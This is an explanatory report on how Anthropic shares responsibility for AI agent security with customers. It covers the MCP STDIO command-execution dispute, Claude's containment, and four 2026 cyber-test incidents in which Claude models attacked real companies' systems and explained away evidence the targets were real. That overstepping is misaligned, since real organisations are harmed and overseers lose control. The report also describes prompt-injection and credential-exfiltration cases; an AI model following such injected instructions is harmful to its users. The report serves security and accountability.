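Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep what they send. Anthropic can override these agreements for models it designates as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may store and review for safety, even when customers use them through Amazon's or Google's cloud. For other models hosted on those clouds, Anthropic has no technical access to what customers' agents read or write, so the deployer has to rely on its own monitoring, or the cloud provider's, to notice a misbehaving agent.

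## How the division worked in practice

Anthropic's position on who should prevent an agent from causing a loss is easier to judge from its practice than from its contracts. The first example is a product for which Anthropic has written down how that responsibility is divided.

### Agents in a customer's own sandbox

Anthropic's Managed Agents service hosts the agent, but a customer can run the agent's tools in a sandbox on its own systems. A program there, called a worker, collects jobs from Anthropic's queue, runs the tools and sends back the results. Anthropic's *Security model*, the documentation for this arrangement, makes Anthropic and the customer each responsible for the parts they run.

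Anthropic secures the queue and the agents' sessions, keeps customers separate from one another, and limits what reaches the agent's context, the material the model works from. The customer has a longer list of duties:

- harden the sandbox image, the template from which each sandbox starts;
- restrict outgoing network traffic to the addresses its tools need;
- protect the keys that give the worker access to the queue, and replace any that may have leaked;
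- give tools only the permissions and folders they need;
- decide how long to keep logs and conversations.

Anthropic also lists what it "cannot do for you." It may notice unusual activity, but it can't know that somebody has stolen a key. It doesn't inspect the sandbox image, so it can't detect malicious code that a supplier slipped in. It can't isolate one tool from another inside the sandbox, and it can't enforce rules about data once the worker receives it.

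Suppose an attacker takes over a tool in such a sandbox and starts copying files to an outside server. Only the customer can restrict the sandbox's network, and Anthropic expects the customer to do so. This division is sensible but incomplete. If the attack began with a prompt injection, the model failed as well, and the duties Anthropic accepts on this page cover the systems around the model but not the model's resistance to attack.

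Some of the customer's duties are easy to miss. Anthropic hosts "memory stores", which keep information for an agent to reuse between sessions. A customer can attach one as read-only, which stops the agent from changing Anthropic's copy. But the agent reads a local copy in the sandbox, and a command it runs there can alter that copy and mislead the agent for the rest of the session. To prevent this, Anthropic tells customers to switch off the agent's command-line tool and give it no custom tool that can write to the sandbox's files. A firm that relied on the "read-only" label would probably not realize it had to do this.

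Anthropic doesn't check whether the customer has done any of this. A firm without security staff may be better off letting Anthropic host the sandbox too, because Anthropic would then run and secure more of the system.

### The dispute over MCP

Responsibility was harder to assign in a 2026 dispute over MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. An application can use MCP's STDIO connection to start a tool as a program on the same machine. The official toolkits, which developers build into their applications, run whatever start-up command the configuration contains. If an application lets untrusted input into that configuration, an attacker may be able to run commands on the machine.

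OX Security, a security company, contacted Anthropic about this on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic. OX published its findings on 15 April. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 150 million downloads of affected software, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. OX also says it ran commands on six live platforms and got a test package into nine of 11 MCP marketplaces.

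All of these figures come from OX, which sells software that looks for the flaw. The 200,000 figure is an estimate. The download count is a poor measure of how many systems are at risk, because the flaw matters only where untrusted input can reach the configuration.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the toolkits so that they ran only commands on an approved list, or only those declared in advance in a manifest. It argued that one such change would protect every application built on the toolkits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that OX also argued that leaving security to developers is dangerous, given their track record on it.

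Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* and elsewhere. OX reports that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitizing inputs, which means checking untrusted text before it reaches the toolkit. Muncaster (2026) adds in *AI Autopsy* that Anthropic updated its security policy to tell developers to take care with STDIO.

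There is a good technical case for this reply. STDIO exists to start programs, and the Model Context Protocol project points out in its security policy that a malicious tool server can run any code once somebody has started it. A list of approved start-up commands wouldn't stop an attacker who hides harmful code in a tool that people willingly install from a marketplace. Such lists can also fail. OX got around the one in Upsonic, one of the products in its findings. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the flaw "looks more like an application-level input validation failure" than a fault in the protocol.

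But Curran also warned that developers must now make the fix in thousands of places, so unsafe configurations will persist for years. OX Security's list of ten affected products shows only three as patched. An approved list in the toolkit would probably have helped most where an attacker could enter commands through an application's own web page, even if its developers had never heard of the problem.

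Other companies also passed responsibility to developers or users. Flyingpenguin reports that LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, replied that application authors must validate untrusted input. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, pointed out that users have to click "accept" before the tool's configuration changes. That leaves the last check to the user, and Anthropic's figures on approval prompts suggest that most users will click "accept".

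Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX contacted the company. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the official toolkits, so the donation doesn't explain why Anthropic left them unchanged. The toolkits also differ from the third-party features for which Anthropic's contract disclaims responsibility, because they weren't another company's product.

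The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project had already made the developers of client applications responsible for part of the security work. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule, now final, that clients offering one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get consent before running it. The project's security guide repeats the rule and recommends, but does not require, that clients run local tool servers in a sandbox. Its security policy warns that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to deployers who run such servers with reduced privileges.

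A new version of the standard came out in July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes stricter authorization and a "stateless" core, in which each request is self-contained. None of the main changes concerns how an application starts a local program. SecurityWeek quotes the internet company Akamai as saying that the new version removes several classes of vulnerability but also adds areas where security depends heavily on how well each implementation is built. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees MCP, warns on its blog that one part of the design "puts more responsibility on tool authors."

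The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, calls for both careful implementation by developers and clearer specifications from the protocol's designers. That is a better answer than either side's. Application developers controlled the untrusted input, as Anthropic argued, but Anthropic controlled the default and could have shipped a restricted version, letting developers who needed to run arbitrary commands switch the restriction off. In March, between OX's first contact and its publication, Anthropic had asked NIST to describe what "secure-by-default" should mean for tools.

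### How Anthropic contains its own agents

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by members of its staff, describes a different form of containment for each of three products.

On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't touch the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, because a programming agent would be of little use without access to it. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts there, reasoning that programmers would understand them. But users approved about 93% of the prompts (the August figure was 97%) and showed signs of fatigue within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox that confines changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default, which cut prompts by 84%.

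Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge technical commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access little beyond the folder the user selects, and keeps passwords outside that machine. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but any fault at start-up made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic now advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise, which relies less on the user than its 2025 framework did.

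Anthropic also reports how well the model itself resists prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

Anthropic admits several failures:

- Claude Code could run code from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust it. Outsiders reported this, and Anthropic made the software wait for the user's agreement.
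- In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences were little help because the request came from the user.
- An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The files left through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to be able to reach. Anthropic added a check that accepts only credentials belonging to the current session.

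In the downloaded-project and Cowork cases, the failure was in software Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic fixed it. Users could hardly have prevented either failure. The February exercise was different because Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network could have stopped it. On a customer's machine, it is up to the customer to set at least some of those limits.

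The established sandboxing tools held up, but components that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Strong isolation also prevents customers' security software from inspecting activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The four test incidents

More serious failures occurred in Anthropic's own testing. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them. Irregular, a specialist company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding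 between the two companies. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic added a January case that its first review had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

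Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and also faulted the models. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had recklessly pursued their task despite the possible harm.

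The finding is based partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world.

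The incidents involved failures on both sides of the usual division. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, and neither company had checked it properly. Anthropic had trained the models that carried on, and it wrote the prompts, which set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic still wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." In the MCP dispute, it had left the fix to the companies downstream. The difference may be that these were Anthropic's own tests of its own models, whereas the unsafe MCP applications belonged to others.

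Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside organisations also test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has asked all of them to seal the sandbox by default, verify the seal before each evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt and monitor every run live. It doesn't ask this of customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation.

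### What smaller deployers can take from this

Ordinary customers have some protection that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. It also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic ran the classifier and auto mode checks itself, when it already knew what to look for.

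But the control that failed was an ordinary network restriction, of the kind Anthropic leaves to customers who host their own sandboxes. Anthropic had a security team and a specialist partner, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during a hardening effort that began in April. It still did not discover the January incident until August. A small firm is at least as likely to leave a connection open by mistake, and less likely to have anyone reading the logs.

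Such a firm can't retrain the model and probably can't build its own classifiers. Even without a large security team, it can block network traffic by default, keep passwords out of the sandbox, and test whether the internet is reachable from inside before giving the agent real data. It should also use established sandboxing tools where it can, since the components that broke were the ones Anthropic built itself.

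These limits protect less when an agent needs broad access, so maintaining the harness matters more. A firm with no one to maintain it may be safer with a finished product such as Cowork, where Anthropic repairs the containment when it fails. The firm's own security software, however, can't monitor what happens inside the containment.
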